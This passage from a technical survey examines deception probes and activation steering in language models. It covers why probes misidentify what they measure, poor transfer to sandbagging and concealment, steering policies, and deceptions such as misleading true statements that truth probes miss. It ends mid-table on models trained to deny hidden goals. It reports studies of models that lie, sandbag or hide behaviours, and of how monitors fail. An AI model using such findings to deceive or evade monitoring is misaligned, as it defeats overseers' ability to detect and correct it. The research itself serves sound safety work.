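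Jayabahu considers another limitation more important. The prompt states the secret, so the mixed-fit probe may be reading a copy of the prompt rather than something the model worked out. A second task tests this by making the model infer the bit. One prompt gives the lengths of two queues and says the bit is 1 if the first is shorter. Other prompts use "longer", so the model needs both the numbers and the rule to determine the bit.

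On this task, the mixed-fit probe for an instructed Gemma model was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. Other linear probes could already read perfectly at layers 8 and 16 which number was larger and which rule applied. The bit became readable only later, so the probe was probably not reading a copied token. But this model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and answered only 73.3% of ally trials correctly. Jayabahu also tried three times to train a model by reward to lie about an inferred bit, and failed each time. The contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 has therefore been shown only for secrets stated in the prompt.

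A variation on the queue task shows the identification problem without any deception in the labels. Every training prompt used the same rule, so "the bit is 1" was equivalent to "the first number is larger". The probe's AUROC was 1.000 as early as layer 8. When Jayabahu reversed the rule without retraining the probe, AUROC fell to 0.000 at layers 16 and 20.

The mixed-fit method also needs labelled examples of deception, which an operator may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. An alternative is to look for computation that differs from what produces trusted answers. Mallen and colleagues detected untruthful answers this way with an AUROC of 0.95, although unusual computation can have causes other than deception. All of Jayabahu's main results come from one game with one-letter answers, which are very different from an agent's written report.

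### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers who compare several prompts or models often train a new probe for each. If the scores differ, the activations or the probes may have changed. Jayabahu separated the two by keeping Llama-3.1-8B's weights fixed and giving the model fifteen versions of an instruction about how to treat rivals.

When Jayabahu trained a new ally-fit probe for each version, the AUROC for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. This would suggest that some wordings made the model suppress the truth. Jayabahu then froze the probe trained on one version and applied it to the other 14, and the range narrowed to between 0.875 and 1.000.

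For one wording, the refitted and frozen probes were both 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen probe had one of 0.986. The activations were identical, so the difference came from the probes. Refitted AUROCs also differed between two wordings under which the model lied to rivals about 80% of the time, at 0.998 for one and 0.080 for the other.

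A frozen probe can also mislead, because the information it reads may move in a new task. When Jayabahu applied mixed-fit probes from the stated-bit task to the inferred-bit task, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on one Gemma model. Newly trained probes reached 1.000 there by layer 24. Jayabahu recommends reporting scores from both frozen and newly trained probes before concluding that a model's representation has changed.

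### Why extra layers or tokens do not help

Nothing in the argument about identical labels depends on what the activations xᵢ contain. They could be single vectors, layer slices or the full grid, and f could be a weighted sum or a large neural network. If two candidate labels agree on every training example, the trained monitor has the same two possible meanings. (A steering vector computed from the same labels has the same ambiguity.)

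Reading a different layer can change which property the probe follows, as it did in Gemma. But a researcher cannot tell which layer is right from the training data or from held-out data of the same kind, since the probes that scored 0.080 and 0.986 had both passed a check on such held-out data. Labelled examples on which the candidates disagree do help. If the candidates agree on a share γ of N examples, they disagree on (1 − γ)N. To get 25 disagreements, which Jayabahu treats as a minimum, a researcher needs on average 100 examples when γ is 75%, 500 when it is 95% and 2,500 when it is 99%, while no number is enough when it is 100%.

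More variety helps only if it produces such disagreements. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B with lies about one subject and tested them on two others. The probes had a perfect AUROC for all six combinations of training and test subject. But the lies all used the same template, and Nyoma acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template. Adding more subjects with the same template would not rule this out.

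Narrow training data can cause a different failure. If every training conversation is in plain English, the labels cannot mean "plain English", because the honest and deceptive examples are both written in it. But the probe may still rely on features that change when people write in another style. The researcher can then keep the labelling rule and add examples in other styles. When two candidate labels coincide, the researcher instead needs examples where they differ.

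### What the instruction-pair probe can learn

The standard deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues learns from prompts that tell the model to be honest or deceptive. Suppose that a model writes its own replies to such prompts, half of them under each instruction. If it lies at rate d₁ under the honest instruction and d₂ under the deceptive one, Jayabahu shows that the labels "instructed to lie" and "lied" agree at the rate

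γ = ½[(1 − d₁) + d₂].

In Jayabahu's game, Gemma always obeyed both the honest and the deceptive instruction, so γ was 1 and labels based on the instruction were identical to labels based on whether it lied. Llama lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so its two sets of labels agreed 78.5% of the time, averaged across the two instructions.

In the original training set, however, the inserted replies are the same under both instructions, so whether a reply is true is unrelated to its label. The probe can learn which instruction was present or what effect it had on the model, but not whether a reply is false. Natarajan and colleagues interpret this effect as deceptive intent, but the training set uses the same label for "the model intends to deceive" and "the prompt asks for deception."

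Jayabahu tested whether a probe for the deceptive instruction also scores actual lies above true answers. The model sometimes disobeyed the instruction, so its replies included both false and true answers. Jayabahu held out one wording of the instruction at a time, and two wordings produced enough answers of both kinds to test. At the last layer, the AUROC for detecting false answers was 0.607 with one wording and 0.080 with the other.

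Ordinary text shows signs of the same problem. Apollo Research, the organisation behind the original probe, noted that the probe gives much lower scores to chat unrelated to deception, and that it may partly detect text about deception instead of deceptive text. Natarajan and colleagues found that it often flagged harmless fiction. In another case, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson protecting the company's reputation was asked about known software problems in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the reply. Another probe, trained on instructions to tell overt lies, correctly scored the reply as honest.

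*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested probes on two datasets. In AI Liar, honest and deceptive examples have different system prompts but identical replies, as in the instruction-pair training set. Four of five probes had AUROCs above 0.95. In Roleplaying, the content of the reply determines whether it is deceptive, and the best probe reached only 0.706. We would expect this gap if the probes detected the instruction. However, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe reached 0.964 on Roleplaying with Llama-3.3-70B, and the paper suggests that larger models may represent truth more clearly. Training on instruction pairs may therefore produce a probe that tracks truth in some models, but it doesn't guarantee one.

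### Transfer between kinds of deception

If instruction pairs define what a probe measures, changing the instruction should affect its AUROC more than changing the facts in the replies. Natarajan and colleagues' results support this. On Gemma 2 9B, the instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the set of facts 2.5%, the layer 2.7% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0% and the layer 5.8%. The layer's shares are small partly because of the design, which on Gemma covered only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42. The shares also describe differences between trained probes, all tested on the same data.

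The largest gain came on a dataset in which models contradict known facts under pressure, where the standard instruction pair gave an AUROC of 0.374 and a pair about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. Both probes were tested on the same activations, so the first probe's failure does not show that the information was missing. Probes trained on part of each test dataset and tested on the rest also reached at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. The difficulty was in learning the right distinction, because the two instruction pairs trained the probes to separate different things.

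A single better instruction pair for all kinds of deception, chosen on separate validation data, raised the mean AUROC over the ten datasets only slightly, from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but that choice used the test results. In a fairer check, Natarajan and colleagues generated a dataset for each of 16 types of deception. The probe meant for a given type beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 datasets and was among the best three of all the probes on 8.

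In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked in the activations for the cause of poor transfer. They trained a probe at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B on deceptive role-play and tested it on reports that conceal insider trading and on sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). They then repeated the training with only some of the 100 principal components that accounted for most of the variation in the role-play activations.

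| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with labelled test-type data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on data of the same type as the test | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The second probe learned its weights entirely from role-play and still transferred well. The role-play labels are therefore compatible with a probe that transfers, but ordinary training produced a different one. In the third version, a language model read examples that scored high or low on each component and judged which components might generalise. Like the second remedy of Christiano and colleagues, this adds a preference between possible probes without adding labelled cases. The third version worked much better for insider trading than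 for sandbagging.

*A deception probe result changed when I averaged different …*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a more extreme result from a small test with other models. Probes trained on role-play tended to score sandbagging responses as less deceptive than the others in all five models tested, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. On Llama-3.2-3B, the AUROC was 0.221 when the probe averaged over the whole response, but 0.577 when a separately trained probe averaged over the last four tokens. Replacing each response with a fixed sentence that stated the chosen answer raised the whole-response AUROC to 0.428 and lowered the last-four-token AUROC to 0.385. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the original responses, so the test does not show how the smaller models represent their own sandbagging.

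The cause of the reversal is unclear. Narrow data may explain it, since the role-play data consists of free dialogue and the sandbagging data of multiple-choice answers, although removing the special formatting tags barely helped. The sandbagging questions come from several benchmarks, and a score based only on each question's source predicted the deception label with an AUROC of 0.946. A probe trained on this data could therefore do well by recognising hazardous subject matter. Yoo and Skapars took their sandbagging data from the same collection, so the 0.869 in the table is also harder to interpret.

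### Changes of style

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. When prompts asked for honest or false answers to factual questions in neutral language, every model's best probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998. The same probes did much worse in eight other styles, such as pirate talk, Shakespearean English and sarcasm. The mean AUROC across these styles was 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

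Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. The mean AUROC rose to 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger one. The meaning of the labels did not change, so the earlier failure came from narrow training data. The improvement also shows that the collapse on the larger model was not a sign that deception is better hidden in larger models.

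Adding styles did not settle what the probes measure. Between 29% and 41% of the examples labelled deceptive may not have been lies, because models sometimes answered correctly when told to answer falsely. Suppose that a share q of the deceptive examples are really honest answers. A perfect lie detector could only rank these at random against the other honest answers, so its AUROC on the given labels would be

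(1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2.

For q between 0.29 and 0.41, a detector of false answers would score between 0.80 and 0.86. Kumar's probes scored at least 0.998 on neutral text, well above that range, so they were probably detecting the instruction or the model's response to it. Correct answers given under an instruction to lie can be used to separate the effect of the instruction from that of lying, which pirate talk cannot do.

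Kumar's probes also transferred poorly between factual lies, role-play and answers that contradicted the model's beliefs. On the two largest models, adjusting the layer to suit the new dataset slightly lowered the scores.

### Which kinds of variety help

Hopkins and colleagues found that training on many kinds of lies did not produce a more general detector, which is evidence against varied labels as a remedy. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie, training on half of their lie types and testing on the rest. The AUROC was 0.95 on types included in training but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones, and combining more datasets did not help. The fine-tuned models could use every layer and token, so the problem is not specific to small probes.

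How well a detector worked on a new type of lie depended on its surface similarity to the lies in the training data. A detector trained on models denying they could draw pictures with text characters also worked on models pretending to be bad at chess. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Each lie type added to the training data may have brought its own cue. In several published examples, the lying version contains something the honest version lacks, such as a threat to shut the model down if it plays chess too well, or a star next to a wrong answer. If most of the training data is like this, adding lie types gives the detector more cues to learn without separating any of them from lying.

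A dataset can separate a cue from lying only if it includes honest and dishonest replies both with and without the cue. In the chess example, it would need to include models that play their best despite the threat and models that play badly on purpose without one. Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests on agents with a hidden side task partly followed this design, because some of the honest steps were taken with the harmful instruction already in the prompt.

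Separating cues in this way depends on accurate labels. Hopkins and colleagues had their labels reviewed and found that 46% were unstable in cases where a model judged its own earlier statements too favourably. A detector trained on such cases may learn to recognise agreement, whether or not the model believed what it said.

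## What can an intervention at one layer change?

When a probe only raises an alarm, a person can still check its mistakes. Some systems skip that check and let the probe's score decide whether to change the model's activations. Fixed steering, by contrast, adds the same vector αv at every token without reading anything. A steering policy multiplies the vector by a gate g, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the activation:

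h̃ = h + g(h)αv.

*GAPS* (2026) describes several such methods. One of them, CAST, sets the gate to 1 when the activation aligns closely enough with a chosen direction and to 0 otherwise.

### A policy inherits its reader's errors

If an honest and a deceptive response give the same reading, the gate has the same value for both, and the policy must treat them alike. In the toy model, the late layer holds (0, a), and a policy can reverse the answer a or leave it alone. Reversing it corrects every lie but also makes every true answer false. Half of the answers are false either way, because the layer no longer contains the truth.

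Whether to steer a response depends on how much damage each kind of error does. Suppose that steering an honest response does 1 unit of damage, failing to steer a deceptive one does 20, and steering always repairs deception. If q is the probability that a response is deceptive given the reading, steering does 1 − q units of damage on average and not steering does 20q. The policy should steer when q exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. The table assumes that 1% of responses are deceptive.

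| What the policy can read | Best rule | Average cost per response |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that separates the cases | Never steer | 0.20 |
| Normal scores, 2 standard deviations apart | Steer above 1.80 | 0.12 |
| A perfect lie detector's score | Steer only deceptive responses | 0 |

With the normal scores, the policy steers 58% of deceptive responses and 3.6% of honest ones. Fixed steering would give a loss of 0.99, which is higher than the loss from doing nothing, but it would be the better choice if more than 4.8% of responses were deceptive.

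Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared fixed steering with two policies on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B. Their system prompts described a mistake that the model had supposedly made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and told it either to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect. The team trained a logistic regression at one layer on the model's replies to 50 such scenarios. Let v̂ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, ρ the activation's position along it, and m the probe's decision boundary. Both policies leave a token alone if ρ is at least m. Otherwise they apply one of these changes:

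- Target: h + (s − ρ)v̂, which moves the token to a fixed position s among the honest examples.
- Mirror: h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂, which reflects the token across the boundary when α is 1.

The target policy raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The mirror policy raised it to 75.5%. In the training data, the label "dishonest" coincided with an instruction to deflect, but the policies also improved honesty without such an instruction. On models fine-tuned to hide a behaviour, an investigating agent using either policy uncovered the behaviour in 80 to 90% of cases, compared with about 40% for an earlier honesty-steering tool.

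Fixed steering lowered Llama's scores on all three tests of general ability. The target policy for honesty also lowered them, because activations from ordinary prompts fell near or below the boundary. The reader classed these activations as dishonest, and the policy moved them all the way to s. The mirror policy made the same classification errors but moved borderline activations only slightly, and it preserved Llama's abilities best.

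### Controllability

Controllability, the counterpart of observability, is about which states an operator can bring about. If u(k) is the operator's input at step k and the matrix B determines which parts of the state the input affects, then

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k).

Starting from zero, the state after n steps is Bu(n−1) + ABu(n−2) + … + A^(n−1)Bu(0). The operator can therefore reach every state exactly when the controllability matrix

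[B, AB, A²B, …, A^(n−1)B]

has rank n. Transposing this matrix gives the observability matrix of a system with Aᵀ in place of A and Bᵀ in place of C, so each result about observability has a counterpart here.

For the earlier car, whose speed adds to its position at each step, the outcomes for the two variables are reversed:

| Input changes | B | AB | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |
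| Position | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |

An operator who can change the car's speed can bring it to any position and speed in two steps, but one who can only shift its position can't change its speed. In contrast, only the position sensor was sufficient for observing the car.

As with observability, the rank does not measure how hard the task is. Moving the car by one unit and stopping it takes speed changes of 1 and −1. If speed had only a hundredth of its effect on position, the same move would take changes of 100 and −100.

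In *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, Mabrok and Zafari (2025) apply these ideas to Mamba, treating tokens as the inputs. They score each token by its influence on all later states and outputs. Recent tokens had more influence than early ones, and influence was concentrated in the middle and late layers. In steering, the input is instead a vector added inside the network.

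### What a change at one layer reaches

An operator can set one token's vector at one layer to any value, but this does not give full control over what the model writes next. Replacing the whole slice determines the rest of that forward pass, as in the "Canberra" test, but when the model processes the next token, it still uses lower-layer keys and values computed from the original text.

Adding a vector at one token changes much less. In an 80-layer model, changing the output of layer 26 at one token affects that token's stored keys and values in the 54 layers above. It does not change the token's keys and values in the first 26 layers, or the vectors of other tokens at layer 26. In the layers above, the steered token still attends to earlier tokens, whose vectors can bring back what the change was meant to remove.

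Steering at layer 26 affects the lower layers only through the generated text. If it changes the word the model picks, the next pass processes the new word from the first layer up. Steering every generated token repeats the intervention at layer 26, but the layers below it still process the prompt and the answer so far without steering.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues found in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) that models sometimes recover this way. They steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 towards topics unrelated to the question. In one case, the model began explaining probability in terms of body positions, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a better answer. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and improved its answer in 3.8%, while four smaller models improved theirs in less than 1%. There were no restarts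 in 7,892 responses without steering.

The text itself explains much of a steered model's self-correction. An unsteered model given an off-topic opening corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, so a model can notice the error without detecting the steering. But on-topic text accounted for only about half of the improvement after a restart. Telling the model to stop if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the restart rate to 31.7%. A model could also resist steering meant to make it honest.

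### When later layers cancel a change

Recovery can also happen within a single pass. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) showed this in diffusion language models, which write by refining a passage over many steps. The researchers used probes at each layer to estimate how far the refinement had progressed, then changed the activations at layer 6 to shift that estimate. The estimate gradually returned in later layers to almost what it would have been without the change, though extreme shifts left a lasting difference.

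Similar effects appear when researchers disable parts of a model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) recounts that when attention heads that help a model name the right person are removed, backup heads take over and heads that opposed the removed ones weaken. McGrath and colleagues found compensation between whole layers in the model Chinchilla 7B and called it the Hydra effect. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, the opposition is already present in the undisturbed model. For example, if each later layer subtracted a tenth of whatever lies along v, only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of a push along v would remain after 20 layers, even though no part of the model had detected anything unusual.

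An intervention at one layer may fail because of the direction it adds, rather than because later layers compensate. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rate how happy or sad a story was after each sentence. Linear probes at layer 9 predicted the ratings well, but adding a probe's weight vector at one layer did not change the ratings. The team attributes this to correction by later layers, and adding such vectors across seven layers did change the ratings. But adding a difference-of-means vector worked at a single layer, so the direction mattered as well as the number of layers.

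One reason is that the best direction for reading a quantity can differ from the direction in which it varies. Suppose an activation is (s + n, n), where s is the story's sadness and n is something unrelated. The best probe for s subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). A change in sadness alone moves the activation along (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) raises s by 2 and lowers n by 1, so steering with the probe's weights also changes n.

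### Steering one layer or several

In the linear example, where later layers shrink a push, seven pushes of size 1 at consecutive layers have less effect than one push of size 7 at the last of those layers. Any advantage of steering several layers must therefore come from the network's nonlinear parts. For example, a very large push takes the vector far outside its normal range, where later layers may respond in ways that harm the text.

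Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, compared the two approaches on MASK with seven models. Their method steers every layer, with strength

α(ℓ) = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²),

which peaks at layer μ and falls off on both sides. Llama-3.1-8B's honesty score rose from 20.8 without steering to 38.0 with this schedule. Single-layer steering had very different effects on three other models:

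| Model | No steering | One layer | Spread over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

Spreading the intervention across layers worked best in six models according to the paper's abstract, but in five according to its conclusion. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from spreading, because the total strength could have been higher too. With a peak of 1, the strengths add up to about 2.5σ, so for any σ above 0.8 the total exceeds the single-layer strength of 2 that the team chose for Llama-3.1-8B. The team held the total fixed when comparing their schedule with random, uniform and block-shaped ones, and theirs did best on both models tested. This shows that the distribution over layers matters, but the comparison did not include a single layer with the same total.

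*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found almost no difference between steering one layer and steering all layers. It steered models to write examples of unfaithful answers, then trained detectors on the examples. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.692 with one-layer steering and 0.697 with all-layer steering. *Selective Steering* (2026) reports that steering all layers uniformly made the text incoherent, because it disturbed layers that do not separate harmful from harmless prompts. The paper recommends steering only layers where the two kinds of prompt lie on opposite sides of zero along the chosen direction.

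Feedback offers a way to set the strength at each layer. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, show that common steering methods correspond to proportional control, in which each correction is a constant K times the current error. If each layer also adds an unwanted amount w, the error follows

e(k+1) = e(k) − Ke(k) + w,

and settles at w/K, not at zero. A larger K shrinks the remaining error but makes the system more likely to oscillate. Engineers usually add an integral term, which accumulates past errors and keeps growing until the error is gone, and a derivative term, which limits overshoot. In tests on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and an untrained 150-layer network, the integral term removed the lasting error and the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

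This method defines its error as the difference between the means of two datasets, measured before deployment. The controller therefore computes its vectors in advance and applies the same ones to every prompt, which makes it a form of fixed steering. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) instead measures the current activation at each layer and scales the correction by its distance from a target, so the corrections depend on the prompt and on readings from many layers. This feedback can bring the measured score to the target, but if the score tracks an instruction to lie rather than lying itself, the controller will correct only the trace that the instruction leaves in the activations.

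### Do many vectors steer equally well?

Researchers often treat a vector that changes behaviour as the model's own representation of honesty or some other trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour cannot single out one vector. For a small push, the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens are approximately

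o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv,

where the Jacobian J contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation. If u lies in the null space of J, then Ju = 0, so

J(v + u) = Jv,

and v + u has the same effect as v. Any multiple of u would do as well, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent.

The experiments tested five traits, including truthfulness and positive sentiment, in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each trait, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed v as a difference of means over 50 pairs of prompts, then altered it by adding random vectors orthogonal to it. They steered the models with the original and altered vectors on 100 new prompts and scored the resulting text with classifiers. The scores differed by an average of 0.119 standard deviations for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. Venkatesh and Kurapath counted differences below 0.2 as negligible,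 but chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.11 between two independent samples of 100.

For sentiment in Llama, v had a cosine similarity of −0.54 with the direction of greatest variation in the activations, so the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions. The resulting sentiment scores still differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

### Testing the null-space argument

The proof assumes that J has a nonzero null space, which may not be true. J has one row per vocabulary entry and one column per number in the activation, and both models have far more vocabulary entries than numbers per vector. J can therefore have full rank, in which case only the zero vector satisfies Ju = 0. The final normalisation almost removes the effect of the vector's length, so one direction per prompt has practically no effect, but nothing else in the architecture guarantees another such direction.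 Many directions may have small effects, as the low effective ranks of Jacobian products suggest, but small effects can add up when the push is large.

The Jacobian also changes with the prompt. The vectors v and v + u are equivalent on every prompt only if u lies in the null space for all of them, but the direction that normalisation ignores differs between prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the null spaces largely coincide because all prompts affect the same few output dimensions, but they did not measure this.

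The null-space estimate uses the covariance of activations on 200 prompts and counts directions with almost no variance as null. But low variance doesn't show that a direction has no effect on the output. If a coordinate is zero on every prompt but the next layer multiplies it by 1,000, it has no variance, yet steering it has a large effect. With one vector per prompt, 200 prompts can also show variation in at most 199 independent directions, so this method would count at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions as null whatever the model does. The printed null fractions, 94% for Llama and 86 to 88% for Qwen, also fit a denominator of 1,000 rather than the stated dimensions of 4,096 and 2,048.

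A direct test on the next-token scores contradicts the idea that most directions are inert. Adding a vector orthogonal to v and equally long changed Qwen's scores by 85 to 105% as much as adding v did, and Llama's by 54 to 84%. The paper emphasises a different ratio, R, which is the effect of adding this orthogonal vector to v divided by the effect of replacing v with a random vector of the same length. R was below 1 for every trait, but this would be true even without a null space, because replacing v with a random vector is a change about √2 times as long. If J scaled all directions equally, R would be 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, and Qwen's values were between 0.67 and 0.73.

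It is also unclear how much v changed the traits. The paper reports that its vectors reliably shifted behaviour, but none of its tables compares trait scores under v with scores without steering. If v had little effect, almost any vector would seem equivalent to it.

The near-opposite pair makes this a serious possibility. Scaled to length 1, the second vector equals −0.54v plus 0.84 times a direction orthogonal to v. If effects are linear, the second vector can match v's effect only if the orthogonal direction raises sentiment about 1.8 times as strongly as v does, since (1 + 0.54)/0.84 ≈ 1.8. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that orthogonal directions have little effect, unless neither vector had much effect on sentiment.

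A version of the conclusion holds even if J has no null space. A trait score is one number per response. For a small push, its change is αg·v, where g is the gradient of the expected score with respect to the activation. Adding any vector u at right angles to g to the push leaves the score the same to first order, even if it changes many token probabilities. With 100 test prompts there are at most 100 gradients, so a subspace of at least 3,996 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions has no first-order effect on any of the 100 scores. We therefore cannot identify a single vector from a good score on such a test, just as we cannot identify what a probe measures from labels that always coincide.

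### Does the model use the direction?

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested more directly whether a successful steering vector recreates the model's own activation. They gave a Qwen model examples of verbs changed from present to past tense, and a Llama model examples of English words translated into Spanish. In a second version of each prompt, they shuffled the answers so the examples no longer showed the task. They then tried to restore the right answer by changing the last token's vector.

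As a reference, they replaced that vector with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. This is guaranteed to succeed because the last replacement puts the correct final vector in place. The table shows how much of the reference effect each one-layer change achieved, measured as the gain in log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative.

| Change at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
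|---|---|---|
| Replace with the correct prompt's vector | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the steering vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the steering vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |

At its usual strength, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. It worked without recreating the state that the model normally reaches at that token and layer. That natural state had little effect, probably because the other tokens still carried the shuffled examples.

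In Llama, other vectors of the same length had little effect or made the right answer less likely. In Qwen, three of these vectors worked at least as well as the steering vector, with effects between 61% and 67%. When Shih and colleagues subtracted the steering vector a few layers after adding it, the task-specific effect disappeared, so adding the vector had not quickly created a lasting state that the model could continue from.

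In their positive example, which provides stronger evidence, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. At layer 12, they changed the activation to encode the opposite bit but left the written token unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random changes of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed accordingly.

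A push towards one answer would not produce this pattern, because the right continuation depends on both the edited bit and the next move. An honesty vector would need a similar test. If it changes whether the model treats a fact as true, later answers that depend on that fact should also change, including answers to questions the researchers did not use to find the vector. Higher MASK scores alone are not enough to distinguish such a change from a general push towards honest-sounding replies.

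## Which deceptions leave nothing for any layer to show?

A lie detector tests for a conflict between a model's statements and its beliefs. Some deceptions involve no such conflict, because the statement is true or because the model lacks the belief that would make it a lie. In these cases, a monitor could record every token at every layer and still find no lie.

### Misleading with true statements

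In the hearing behind the American case *Bronston v. United States*, an examiner asked Mr. Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had a personal account. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) uses the exchange to dispute Smith and colleagues' claim that a detector of knowing falsehoods would catch every strategic deception.

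Berger first tested whether three small open models could mislead in this way. Each of 97 questions came with an honest answer, a false one and a misleading one that was not false. For the question of which industry Broadcom operates in, the misleading answer was that Broadcom originally manufactured LEDs. When the prompt asked for deception without lying and gave two worked examples, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading answer 74 times, Llama-3.1-8B 67 times and Mistral-7B 22 times. Random choice would give about 32. Without the worked examples, the counts were 50, 34 and 16.

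Berger then trained truth probes on a separate set of true and false statements. Each probe combined the outputs of ten attention heads chosen from all layers. Berger trained one version on isolated statements and the other on statements that answered a question in a dialogue. The table shows how often each probe classed an answer as false.

| Model | Training statements | Misleading truths | Lies | Honest answers |
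|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Isolated | 54% | 84% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | In dialogue | 74% | 84% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Isolated | 47% | 84% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | In dialogue | 64% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Isolated | 57% | 79% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | In dialogue | 82% | 65% | 19% |

The probes trained on isolated statements missed about half of the misleading truths. A perfect truth probe would miss all of them, so it is more puzzling that these probes caught so many. Berger suggests that a probe trained on dialogues may learn to detect deceptiveness. It may also learn to detect answers that do not fit the question. For example, the misleading answer to the question of what a hippopotamus eats described the prey of most African predators. Testing the probes on honest but irrelevant answers would separate the two explanations, but the test set had none. The Mistral results are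 the least informative, because Mistral's dialogue probe classified only 61% of ordinary test statements correctly.

In this second experiment, Berger fed the prepared answers through each model without any instruction to deceive, so the results show a model's activations when it reads a misleading sentence. Those activations may differ when a model chooses the sentence in order to mislead. Berger proposes looking in that case for second-order beliefs, meaning what the model represents its listener as believing. An answer would count as deceptive if the model expected it to leave the listener with a belief that the model takes to be false. A truth probe cannot detect this, however many layers it reads, because it is trained to judge only whether the sentence is true.

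Omissions cause the same problem for monitors of agents. When Zhang and colleagues widened their target from false reports to include concealment and equivocation, the share caught at a 2% false-positive rate fell from 56.8% to 35.9%. False reports still made up most of the positive cases, so the result is weak evidence of how well a probe can detect concealment alone.

Smith and colleagues suggest questioning a model after it has misled someone with a true statement and testing its replies. The model might deny having misled anyone, and that denial would be a lie, which a lie detector could catch. But this works only if the model believes that it misled someone.

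### The same denial from different models

Denials of hidden goals directly test whether a probe can find such a belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each with a hidden behaviour it had learned to deny. Seven came from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The team asked each model about its own goal, which it would be lying to deny, and about the other models' goals, which it could deny honestly. In one comparison, two models denied having the same goal, which only one of them had. With their reasoning removed, the conversations had the same structure, and the axial probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

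The team trained a separate probe for each of the eight models by running only FIBS transcripts through that model. Nearly every falsehood in FIBS can be identified from the conversation itself, and the training data included no labelled examples of hidden goals. What the probes learned from contextual falsehoods therefore carried over to introspective ones.

The next table gives the axial probe's results for each model. The team removed the model's reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" before taking the reading. In the last column, the conversation also included an earlier example of the hidden behaviour.

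| Hidden behaviour | AUROC | Lies caught at 2% false positives | AUROC with an example |
|---|---|---|---|
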